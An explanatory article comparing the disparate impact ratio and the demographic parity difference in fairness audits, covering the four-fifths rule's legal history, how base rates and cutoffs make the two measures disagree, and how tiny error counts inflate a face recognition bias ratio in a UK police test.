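# Ratios and differences as measures of disparity between two groups, and how small groups distort them

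## The two measures and where they come from

A fairness audit checks whether a decision process treats groups of people differently. The process may be a panel of recruiters, a written exam or software that ranks job applications. The groups are usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, such as women or members of a racial minority. The simplest audits compare the rates at which two groups receive some outcome, without considering why any one person succeeded or failed.

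An auditor can compare two groups' rates by dividing one by the other, which gives the disparate impact ratio, or by subtracting one from the other, which gives the demographic parity difference. Both measures use the same counts, yet they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a disparity is large or getting worse, especially when the outcome is rare. Small groups add a separate problem, because chance alone can produce a large gap in a group of a few dozen people.

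### Definitions and a running example

The *positive rate* is the share of a group that receives the outcome the auditor is counting. That outcome may be good or bad for the person who receives it, such as a job interview or a fraud investigation. The *reference group* is the group whose positive rate the other group's is compared with. The *disparate impact ratio*, or the ratio, is the compared group's positive rate divided by the reference group's. The *demographic parity difference*, or the difference, is the reference group's positive rate minus the compared group's, in percentage points.

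Throughout, A is the reference group and B the compared group. The symbols p_A and p_B stand for the true positive rates, meaning the shares that the process would arrive at if it went on handling the same kinds of people indefinitely. In these terms:

- ratio = p_B / p_A
- difference = p_A − p_B

An auditor never observes the true rates p_A and p_B, and has to estimate each one from a group of n people. If x of them received the outcome, the estimate is x/n. The number x is the *count of positives*, and it often matters more than the group size n.

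One invented case will run through the text. A screening tool reads job applications and advances some of them to interview.

| | Group A (reference) | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, n | 1,000 | 40 |
| Advanced, x | 100 | 2 |
| Measured positive rate, x/n | 10% | 5% |

The ratio is 5/10, or 0.5, so the tool advances applicants from group B at half the rate of applicants from group A. The difference is 5 percentage points, or 0.05, so out of every hundred applicants from each group, it advances five fewer from B.

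Parity is 1 on the ratio and 0 on the difference. A ratio below 1 goes with a difference above 0, and both mean that group B receives the outcome less often. If the auditor makes B the reference group instead, the difference only changes sign, from 5 points to −5, but the ratio becomes its reciprocal, going from 0.5 to 2. For the same reason, a lower limit of 0.8 corresponds to an upper limit of 1.25. Whether a low ratio is a disadvantage depends on whether people want the outcome. If the tool had been flagging applications as fraudulent at these same rates, a ratio of 0.5 would favor group B.

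The measured rates vary by chance even if the tool never changes. The tool may always give the same application the same answer, but who applies during the months an audit covers is partly luck. If the true rate for group B were 10%, a batch of 40 applicants would contain four successes on average, and batches with two or six would not be unusual. Over the 1,000 applicants in group A, luck largely cancels out.

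### The four-fifths rule

The ratio comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both held back Black workers disproportionately. Under *Griggs*, a worker could win without showing that the employer meant to discriminate.

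A doctrine about unequal effects needs some way to judge when a disparity is too large. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission set the threshold at 80 percent in 1972, in guidelines that drew on a panel of 32 professionals. In 1978 the Departments of Justice and Labor, the Civil Service Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted that threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Until then federal agencies had been giving employers inconsistent advice about hiring tests.

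Under the Guidelines, an employer works out the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the result is below four-fifths, the agencies will generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, and if it is above four-fifths they generally will not. Raghavan and Kim illustrate the rule in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* with an employer that selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.74, which is below four-fifths.

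Employers had to validate a test only if it had adverse impact. Validation, which means providing evidence that the test measures something the job requires, was complicated and expensive, so employers had good reason to care about the exact figure. The agencies themselves called it a "rule of thumb" and a practical device for finding "serious discrepancies", and they declined to apply it to individual complaints. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was significant in statistical and practical terms. A larger one might not count if the numbers were small, or if a recruitment drive had changed the pool of applicants. An employer that works hard to attract applicants from a disadvantaged group may well lower that group's selection rate, and it would be awkward for the rule to penalize that effort.

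### What courts do with it

US courts do not treat the four-fifths rule as a legal test. The Supreme Court described it in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that judges should not treat it as generally decisive. On Raghavan and Kim's reading of the case law, a ratio below 0.8 can be enough to make an employer justify its practice, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Courts have ruled for employers with ratios below 0.8 and against employers with ratios above it.

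Judges rely more on tests of statistical significance, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. These measure how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if the two groups had equal chances. Courts apply a conventional cutoff of 10%, 5% or 1%. Raghavan and Kim use two imaginary firms to show why the ratio cannot measure this. Firm 1 has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires 30 men and 20 women. Firm 2 has ten of each and hires three men and two women. At both firms the ratio is 0.67 and the difference is 10 percentage points, so neither measure distinguishes them. But if Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have found adverse impact against men. The same swap at Firm 1 would only have raised the ratio to 0.72.

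Even a significant result is only the first stage of a case. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the worker may then argue that a less discriminatory practice would have worked as well. An audit that reports a ratio of 0.5 completes the first stage at most.

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing it. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion criticizes the validation requirements at length but does not discuss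 the four-fifths rule. The federal personnel office (OPM) has since deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Title VII itself has not changed, and private and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Supreme Court has also agreed to decide, in a school-admissions case, whether people who claim that a race-neutral policy targets them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026).

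### From law into machine learning

Computer scientists adopted the ratio from the law and dropped most of its qualifications. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), an influential early paper by Feldman, Friedler, Moeller and colleagues, turned the four-fifths rule into a formal definition, under which a data set has disparate impact if the protected group's positive rate is no more than 0.8 of the other group's. This definition fixes the reference group in advance, whereas the Guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate. The paper also proposed a way to alter the data so that a model could no longer predict a person's group from the remaining attributes.

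The ratio also gained a new use. Courts and agencies calculate it after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves a closer look, but a developer can calculate it before release and keep adjusting the model until it clears 0.8. Raghavan and Kim see new problems in this, including the incentives it creates and how easily the measure can be gamed. They also think developers are mistaken if they expect a ratio above 0.8 to keep them within the law.

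Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in machine-learning models. Its *Common fairness metrics* says more bluntly that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law, and that people who apply it may feel legally safe without justification. For this reason, Fairlearn avoids legal vocabulary and calls the disparate impact ratio the demographic parity ratio, which is calculated the same way.

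The difference has a more academic origin. It grew out of *statistical parity*, the requirement that a decision be statistically independent of a person's group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal positive rates. Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues discussed statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), partly to argue that it is not enough to make a decision fair. They also allowed for parity that holds only up to some tolerance. With only two possible outcomes, that tolerance is a cap on the difference between the positive rates. Later writers mostly call the same idea *demographic parity*, though some call it independence, group fairness or even disparate impact.

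Fairlearn calculates both measures. Its difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, and its ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. In the documentation's example, a model selects three of the four people in one group, three of the six in a second and four of the eight in a third, so the rates are 75%, 50% and 50%. The difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.67. Because the difference can never be negative and the ratio can never exceed 1, neither number on its own shows which group had the lower rate. New York City's audit rule for hiring tools also uses the highest rate as its reference.

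A toolkit will return 0.67 for groups of four, six and eight people, and a reader can't tell from that number how small the groups were. Auditors can have good reasons for dividing people into groups this small. Fairlearn's developers give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men who applied were more likely to get in than women. The pattern mostly vanished within departments, where four of the 85 showed a bias against women and six a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Because of cases like this, an auditor will want to break the figures down by department, job or site, and perhaps by race and sex together. Each breakdown leaves fewer people in each group, and more comparisons make it more likely that one will look bad by chance. The 40 applicants in group B could easily be what remains of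 a much larger pool after this kind of division.

### The limits of 0.8 and 0.1

An audit that ends in a pass or a fail needs a limit for each measure it uses. For the ratio, practitioners usually borrow 0.8 from the Guidelines. For the difference, a common choice is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Both limits are conventions. The 0.8 limit has a history as a way to tell enforcement agencies where to look first, but that history gives no reason to apply it to a loan model or a fraud detector. The 0.1 limit has no such history. The Guidelines set no limit on the difference, and Fairlearn's developers explain that 0 means parity but do not name a value at which a gap becomes unacceptable.

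The two limits can give opposite results for the same tool. The screening tool in the running example has a ratio of 0.5, far below the 0.8 limit, and a difference of 0.05, half the 0.1 limit. An auditor who uses the ratio would report a serious disparity, while a colleague who uses the difference would pass the tool on the same 1,040 applications.

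## How the overall rate changes what each measure shows

The two auditors disagree because the tool advances so few people, not because of chance. They would still disagree if the measured rates of 10% and 5% were the true rates.

### From the ratio to the difference

Group B's rate is group A's rate multiplied by the ratio. Subtracting it from group A's rate gives

- difference = p_A − (p_A × ratio) = p_A × (1 − ratio)

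The term in the last brackets is the proportional shortfall, which is the gap between the two groups' rates as a fraction of group A's rate. For the screening tool the shortfall is one half, so the difference is half of 10%, or 5 percentage points. The same shortfall would produce a difference of 25 points if the tool advanced 50% of group A, and 1 point if it advanced 2%. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires the reference group's rate.

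The table below applies the formula to a ratio of exactly 0.8. The last column instead solves the formula for the ratio at which the difference reaches 10 points.

| Group A's rate, p_A | Group B's rate at a ratio of 0.8 | Difference at a ratio of 0.8 | Ratio at a difference of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 points | impossible |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.80 |
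| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.89 |

The ratio limit of 0.8 and the difference limit of 0.1 coincide only where 0.2 × p_A equals 0.1, which is at a reference rate of 50%. Below that rate, the ratio limit is stricter. Any difference above 10 points then gives a ratio below 0.8, but many ratios below 0.8 come with differences under 10 points, as the screening tool's does. Above 50%, the difference limit is stricter. If 90% of group A and 75% of group B pass a test, the ratio of 0.83 meets the four-fifths limit, but the difference of 15 points exceeds the 0.1 limit. An auditor who applies one limit to every system is therefore strict with some and lenient with others, depending only on how selective each system is.

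Group B's rate cannot fall below zero, so the difference cannot exceed p_A. This matters for selective processes, where p_A is small. A tool that advances 8% of group A and nobody from group B has a difference of 0.08, which is within the 0.1 limit. Whenever group A's rate is below 10%, a tool stays within that limit however few members of group B it advances.

A ratio above 1 also has a ceiling, because no rate can exceed 100%. If group A's rate is 80%, group B's can be at most 1.25 times as high. Houweling, Kunst, Huisman and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found that such ceilings partly explain why inequalities in maternal and child health look larger in some countries than in others. They noted that where nearly everyone has a bad outcome, the ratio has to be low, so a low ratio there is not an achievement.

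### Counting successes or counting failures

An auditor also has to decide which outcome to count. The screening tool rejects 90% of group A and 95% of group B. The difference in rejection rates is −5 points, the same figure as before with its sign changed. But the ratio of rejection rates is 95/90, or 1.06, and it looks like near-parity. In general,

- ratio of rejection rates = (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A) = 1 + difference / (1 − p_A)

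When a process rejects almost everyone, the denominator 1 − p_A is close to 1, so the ratio of rejection rates can exceed 1 by only slightly more than the difference between them. An auditor who applied the mirror-image limit of 1.25 to the ratio of rejection rates would pass the tool.

The ratio of two groups' rejection rates is generally not the reciprocal of the ratio of their selection rates, even though 1.25 is 1/0.8. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review written for lawyers and their statistical consultants, warns against treating the two as reciprocals. Swapping the groups turns a ratio into its reciprocal, but neither of these ratios can be calculated from the other without the underlying rates. The mistake matters because American housing cases usually compare rejection rates, with 1.25 as the rule of thumb, while hiring cases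 compare selection rates.

No principle settles which outcome to count. In *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014), James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who has written about these measures since 1987, observes that lawyers usually count successes in hiring and promotion, but rejections in lending and suspensions in school discipline. His example from health care is mammography. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of white women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0%, and the share of Hispanic women from 45.2% to 60.2%. The Hispanic rate of having a mammogram rose from 86% of the white rate to 89%, so the disparity shrank by that measure, but the Hispanic rate of going without one rose from 1.16 times the white rate to 1.24 times, so it grew by the other. Statisticians at the National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency, noticed this conflict in 2005 and recommended counting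 the adverse outcome for every health disparity. That makes reports consistent, but it gives no reason to believe the second trend over the first.

### Boston's hair tests

The First Circuit faced the same choice in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Starting in 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair every year for cocaine and four other kinds of drug. The department fired officers who tested positive and were not cleared by a medical review or a second test, unless they agreed to seek rehabilitation and accept 45 working days of unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs sued, denying that they had used cocaine and arguing that the test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people.

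Over eight years the department recorded 55 positive results in 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets, and 30 in 10,835 tests of white officers and cadets. The white group is the reference group in the figures below.

| | Black | White | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested positive | 1.30% | 0.28% | 4.7 | −1.03 points |
| Passed | 98.70% | 99.72% | 0.99 | 1.03 points |

Black officers were nearly five times as likely to fail and 99% as likely to pass. The parties argued over such descriptions in their briefs, but the court called them unhelpful and asked instead whether chance could explain the pattern. Over the whole period, the results were more than seven standard deviations from what equal chances would produce, so chance could not plausibly explain them. The court added that this did not make the disparity large.

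The trial judge had ruled for the police department, holding that even a statistically significant disparity does not count unless it is also large enough to matter in practice. The judge used the four-fifths rule to measure that, and the ratio of pass rates was well above the rule's 0.8 limit. The First Circuit rejected the argument, partly because the rule does not define "selection rate" for decisions about whom to fire.

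The judges imagined a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. If the selection rate is the share who keep their jobs, the rates are 82% and 100%, and the department passes the rule. If it is the share who are fired, the firings count as adverse impact, but so would firing a single Black officer and no one else. The judges then imagined the department giving a raise to three of its Black officers and 12 of its white officers, or 0.6% and 1%. The ratio of 0.6 fails the rule, although the raises affect far fewer people, and much less severely, than the firings. Under the formula above, the rule allows a difference of up to 20 points when nearly everyone in the reference group keeps a job, but only up to 0.2 points when 1% of that group get a raise.

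The court allowed that the rule might still be useful to agencies, and to employers who do not want to do fuller statistics, but it refused to let the rule decide a case in either direction. It also declined to replace the rule with another measure of size. The judges wrote that statisticians have no agreed test of practical importance, and that the importance of a gap depends on what happens to people. A small rise in mild side effects may be acceptable in a drug when the same rise in deaths would not be. Plaintiffs in the First Circuit can therefore complete the first stage of a case without proving that a disparity is large. These plaintiffs had done so, and in 2016 the court let the case continue. According to Jackson Lewis' *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, the court held that a jury could reasonably find that following up a positive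 hair test with random urine tests would have served the department as well.

The judges could avoid choosing between 0.99 and 4.7 because they only had to decide whether the lawsuit could proceed. An auditor who has to report how big a disparity is, or whether it has grown since last year, can't avoid that choice.

### Trends that run in opposite directions

Suppose the employer in the running example needs more staff, and the tool starts advancing 20% of group A and 12% of group B. The ratio moves closer to parity, rising from 0.5 to 0.6, but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 8. This happens because the ratio depends on percentage changes and the difference on point changes. Group B's rate grew by a larger percentage than group A's (140% against 100%) but by fewer points (7 against 10).

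Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out exactly when this can happen. The two researchers, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), call the higher rate p and the lower rate q, and write δp and δq for the changes over some period. The difference grows if δp is greater than δq. The ratio p/q moves away from 1 if

- (p + δp) / (q + δq) > p / q

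which simplifies to δp/p > δq/q, so the higher rate must grow by the larger percentage. Three results follow.

- If both rates rise, the only possible conflict is a growing difference with a ratio moving toward 1.
- If both rates fall, the only possible conflict is a shrinking difference with a ratio moving away from 1.
- If one rate rises and the other falls, the measures always agree.

Infant mortality in the United States is the standard example of falling rates. Health researchers usually track the size of the difference and ignore its sign. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between Black and white infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. These figures imply that the white rate fell from about 27 per 1,000 to 8.5 and the Black rate from about 44 to 17.6. The Black rate fell by more deaths per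 1,000 births, but the white rate fell by a larger percentage.

The two measures don't usually conflict, at least from one year to the next. In Moonesinghe and Beckles's annual figures for 1999 to 2010, they moved in opposite directions in only two of the 11 yearly changes. Over the whole period the Black rate fell by 19% and the white rate by 10%, and both measures improved. Moonesinghe and Beckles also calculated how often the measures would disagree if each rate rose by a random amount between zero and 100%. The chance is higher when the rates start further apart. It is about 3% for rates of 20% and 19%, 25% for 20% and 10%, and approaches one half as the lower rate approaches zero. Real changes are not random, and a common cause usually affects both rates at once, so these figures are a guide at best. Still, auditors looking at large ratios seem the most likely to see contradictory trends.

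When rates rise, the ratio between two groups can fall while the difference grows. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) cites obesity figures for American men between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men, so the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41 while the difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points. Machine-learning audits produce such cases too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports a fairness adjustment that moved a lending model's ratio from 0.653 to 1.042 while its difference rose from 0.009 to 0.031, although the two measures do not compare the same pair of groups.

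### Moving a cutoff and leaving the people alone

In these examples, people's circumstances may have changed along with the overall rate. Scanlan isolates the effect of the rate by changing only the pass mark on a test. In his example, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The examiners then lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail.

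All the measures have changed, even though everyone's score is the same. The ratio of failure rates has risen from 1.85 to 2.60. The ratio of pass rates has risen from 0.79 to 0.92, so the test now satisfies the four-fifths rule, which it violated before. The difference in pass rates has fallen from 17 percentage points to 8.

People who scored between the old cutoff and the new one now pass. They make up 15 of every 20 original failures in the advantaged group and 24 of every 37 in the disadvantaged group, where a larger share of failures scored far below the old cutoff. The advantaged group's failure rate therefore falls by a larger percentage (75% against 65%), but because the disadvantaged group's pass rate started lower, it rises by a larger percentage (38% against 19%).

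The screening tool behaves the same way. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, rates of 10% and 5% mean the two groups' average scores are 0.36 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its center. Suppose the employer keeps the same tool and applicants and only lowers the score needed to advance.

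| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Ratio of advancement rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.06 | 5.0 points |
| 50% | 35.8% | 0.72 | 1.28 | 14.2 points |
| 90% | 82.1% | 0.91 | 1.79 | 7.9 points |

Suppose the limits are 0.8 for the ratio of advancement rates, 1.25 for the ratio of rejection rates and 0.1 for the difference. The tool then fails only the four-fifths rule at the strictest cutoff, all three checks at the middle one, and only the rejection limit at the most generous. An employer that knows which check its auditor uses could pass by moving the cutoff, without making the scores any fairer.

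The pattern also holds in real distributions, which are less regular than bell curves. Scanlan uses American incomes in 2004, when 24.7% of Black people and 10.8% of white people were below the poverty line. Lowering the line to 75% of its official level increases the ratio of poverty rates from 2.29 to 2.48, while raising it to 125% reduces the ratio to 2.08. The difference grows as the line rises, from 10.6 percentage points at the lowest line to 16.1 at the highest.

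### The dispute over which measure is right

Scanlan concludes that none of the usual measures reliably compares disparities when the overall rate differs. He argues this using four hypothetical employers who hire from the same labor market.

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 22.6% |
| C | 70% | 51% |
| D | 80% | 63.4% |

The ratio of hiring rates ranks A as the worst employer and D as the best, while the ratio of rejection rates ranks D worst and A best. The difference ranks C worst, followed by B, D and A. The odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of being hired, gives a fourth order. Scanlan generated all four employers' rates from one pair of bell curves half a standard deviation apart, so the employers differ only in how many people they hire. He thinks it absurd to call one employer more biased in hiring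 and another more biased in rejecting, since every decision to hire is also a decision not to reject.

His alternative is to use the two rates to estimate the distance between the curves that would have produced them, which he calls the estimated effect size. For the poverty figures it is 0.54 or 0.55 at all three lines, as expected of a measure unaffected by the overall rate. The method also gives about 0.55 for Boston's positive tests, so a disparity that looks trivial in pass rates is about as large, on this scale, as the racial disparity in poverty.

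Scanlan thinks the mistake has had consequences. A 2005 study in the journal *Circulation* examined a program of public report cards on coronary bypass surgery. Afterwards, the white surgery rate had risen from 3.6% to 8.0% and the Black rate from 0.9% to 3.0%. The study reported a growing racial disparity because the difference had risen from 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Meanwhile, the Black rate had climbed from a quarter of the white rate to three-eighths, and Scanlan's estimate had shrunk from 0.57 to 0.48. Commentators nonetheless concluded that paying hospitals for performance would widen disparities. Massachusetts responded by adding a disparity criterion, derived from the difference, to its Medicaid payment scheme. Scanlan also accuses federal regulators of urging lenders and schools to relax their standards while judging them by the ratio of rejections or suspensions, which relaxed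 standards tend to raise.

Scanlan's method assumes bell curves, though he concedes that researchers can rarely be sure of this assumption and sometimes know it is wrong, as when a group has already been through some earlier selection. The assumption matters most when the outcome is rare. Boston's figure of 0.55 depends on the shape of the outermost 1% of each curve, where there is little data to check it. Houweling and colleagues found the same general tendency in their data, but also exceptions. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had comparatively low child mortality, yet their ratios between poor and rich were only 1.15 and 1.01. These exceptions don't contradict Scanlan, who claims only a tendency and thinks the departures from it are what researchers should study. But they do mean that a fall in the overall rate is not enough reason to dismiss a rising ratio as arithmetic.

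A more basic objection is that Scanlan assumes what a measure of disparity is for. In his test example, lowering the cutoff leaves the estimated effect size unchanged but reduces the share of the disadvantaged group that fails from 37% to 13%. For the 24 people in every hundred who now pass, the problem was failing the test, not the disparity in scores. Harper and colleagues base their position on judgments like this. In their view, someone who reports only the ratio implicitly takes the strict egalitarian position that equality matters in itself, whatever happens to the rates, while someone who also looks at the difference can give weight to everyone becoming better off.

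Between 1990 and 2005, the ratio of Black to white death rates from prostate cancer rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000 men. If a new treatment then cut the white rate to 1 and the Black rate to 2.2, the ratio would return to about its 1990 level, even though almost nobody would be dying of the disease.

Scanlan first answers that whether an employer is biased, or whether the causes of a disparity have weakened, is a question of fact that values cannot settle. He also says that people who present the choice as one between the ratio and the difference overlook the ratio for the opposite outcome. Whenever the first ratio and the difference show opposite trends, this second ratio agrees with the difference. He is right about that, and the formula for the ratio of rejection rates explains it. Measures can conflict only when both rates move in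 the same direction. The ratio of survival rates differs from 1 by the difference divided by a survival rate. If both death rates fall and the difference shrinks, a smaller difference is divided by a larger survival rate, so the ratio must move toward 1.

That still does not establish a single correct measure. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* treats choosing the second ratio as another value judgment. When an outcome has both a floor and a ceiling, an analyst has to decide whether to compare attainments or shortfalls, and whether to use a ratio or a difference.

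Much of the dispute goes away once the question is specific. An auditor who wants to know whether a retrained model separates two groups more sharply than the old one did is asking Scanlan's question. The model's scores are usually on file, so the auditor can compare the curves directly instead of guessing at them from two percentages, as Scanlan had to. An auditor who wants to know how many people lose out is asking something closer to Harper and colleagues' question, and can use the difference, which gives the number of people per hundred. The ratio is most useful for noticing that one group gets a small fraction of what another gets, which the difference tends to hide when the outcome is rare. None of these uses supports a conclusion about trends from one measure alone.

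This is why analysts are commonly advised to report both the difference and the ratio. Harper and colleagues recommend using the broadest possible range of measures and stating explicitly the values behind the choice. When both groups' rates of an adverse outcome are falling, Moonesinghe and Beckles count a shrinking difference with a ratio moving away from 1 as some progress, but not enough, because a disparity cannot disappear unless the ratio eventually reaches 1. Scanlan's objection that two flawed measures do not add up to a sound one has some force here. The simplest protection is to publish the two rates, so that readers can calculate the difference and both ratios and see whether the overall rate has changed.

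*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes guidelines from 2020 in which the US Labor Department's office for federal contractors combined both measures. The office was unlikely to find a disparity of practical importance if the ratio was at least 0.8, likely to if it was between 0.7 and 0.8, and very likely to if it was lower. It added the difference for low selection rates, where a ratio can fall below 0.8 with few people affected. In those cases it was unlikely to find practical importance if the difference was 2 points or less, likely to if it was between 2 and 5, and very likely to if it was above 5. A 2-point difference matches a ratio of 0.8 when the reference group's rate is 10%, so it suits selective hiring far better than the 0.1 limit, which matches that ratio only when the rate is 50%. The screening tool, with a ratio of 0.5 and a difference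 of 5 points, would have fallen in the most serious band on the ratio and at the top of the middle band on the difference.

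## Rare outcomes and groups with no positives at all

The rarer an outcome is, the larger the ratio between two groups' rates can be while the difference stays small. If the reference group's rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. Operators of face recognition systems try to keep the rate of false matches, in which a photograph is matched to the wrong person, as close to zero as they can, so ratios in an audit of these errors often involve dividing by a number close to zero.

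### A ratio of 138 in a police database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people in custody, usually to identify someone in security camera or phone footage. These figures come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test it commissioned from the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were still using the version Cognitec released in 2020, though the company has updated the software several times since.

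The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, of whom 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The testers assembled about 180,000 police photographs, balanced by sex and across the three main ethnic groups, and ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose own pictures they had left out. The software returns candidates whose similarity scores are above a threshold. Since the right person was missing, any candidate it returned was a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate.

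The table gives the false positive rates at five thresholds, with white volunteers as the reference group. The differences are shown without their minus signs. The second column comes from separate searches for volunteers who were in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | Asian | Black | White | Black–white ratio | Black–white difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | 0 |
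| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.6 points |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 138 | 5.5 points |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 | 21.3 points |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 39.4 points |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black volunteer was about 138 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white volunteer, and a search for an Asian volunteer 100 times as likely. The differences are 5.5 and 4.0 percentage points. An auditor who applied the usual limit of 10 percentage points to the difference would pass the software, but the ratio for Black volunteers is more than a hundred times the limit of 1.25.

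The ratio looks more precise than it is. The laboratory rounded the white rate to 0.04%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.035% to 0.045%. From rounding alone, the Black–white ratio could be anywhere from 122 to 157, and the Asian–white ratio from 89 to 114. The differences would change by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

Chance matters much more than rounding. The laboratory did not publish the number of searches or errors for each ethnic group, but it did publish standard errors, and the one for the white rate is 0.04%, as large as the rate itself. The two are equal when a single volunteer accounts for all of a group's errors. If two volunteers had produced one error each, the standard error would have been only about 0.7 times the rate. The rate for white men was 0.0%, so the volunteer was a woman, and most likely the software made one false match in one search for her.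 Without her error, the white rate would have been zero and the ratio undefined. A similar error for another white volunteer would have doubled the white rate and cut the ratio to about 69.

The disparity itself is still well supported, because the laboratory found that the white rate differed significantly from the Black and Asian rates (p < 0.001), but the ratio of 138 is doubtful. By Scanlan's bell-curve method, the Black and white score curves are 1.22 standard deviations apart at a threshold of 0.7 and 1.26 apart at 0.75, but 1.75 apart at 0.8. If the distance had stayed near 1.24, the white rate at 0.8 would have been about 0.23% and the ratio about 24. The method may not be reliable this far out in the tail, and one error is too little evidence to tell.

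Whether changing the threshold reduced the disparity depends on the measure. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 cut the ratio from 138 to 4.4, but the difference grew from 5.5 points to 39.4, and half of all searches for Black volunteers returned a wrong person. Raising it to 0.85 cut the difference to 0.6 points and left the ratio undefined. The National Physical Laboratory also observed that applying a threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups but makes false matches less frequent for everyone. At 0.9 the software made no false matches, but it missed the right person in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. At 0.8 it missed the right person in between 0.6% and 1.3% of searches in every group.

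The Home Office did not name the threshold that police use, but said the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time at that setting. In the test, this happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches are most common. The test rates do not apply directly to police searches, because the real database holds about a hundred times as many photographs and each one is another chance of a false match. Trained operators and investigating officers also check every candidate by eye. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that, it says, can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the old algorithm also had no significant variation in false positives at 0.85, where there were too few errors for a gap to reach significance.

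The number of people wrongly listed in each group depends on whom the police search for, which neither measure shows. A false match harms someone in the database, usually a person of the same ethnicity and sex as the one the police are looking for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

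### Subtracting error rates or dividing them

Face recognition researchers have argued about ratios and differences too. They usually count errors per comparison of two photographs. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that the software accepts as the same person, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it rejects. Testers want a single score that covers both errors across many demographic groups, and two research institutes have proposed one.

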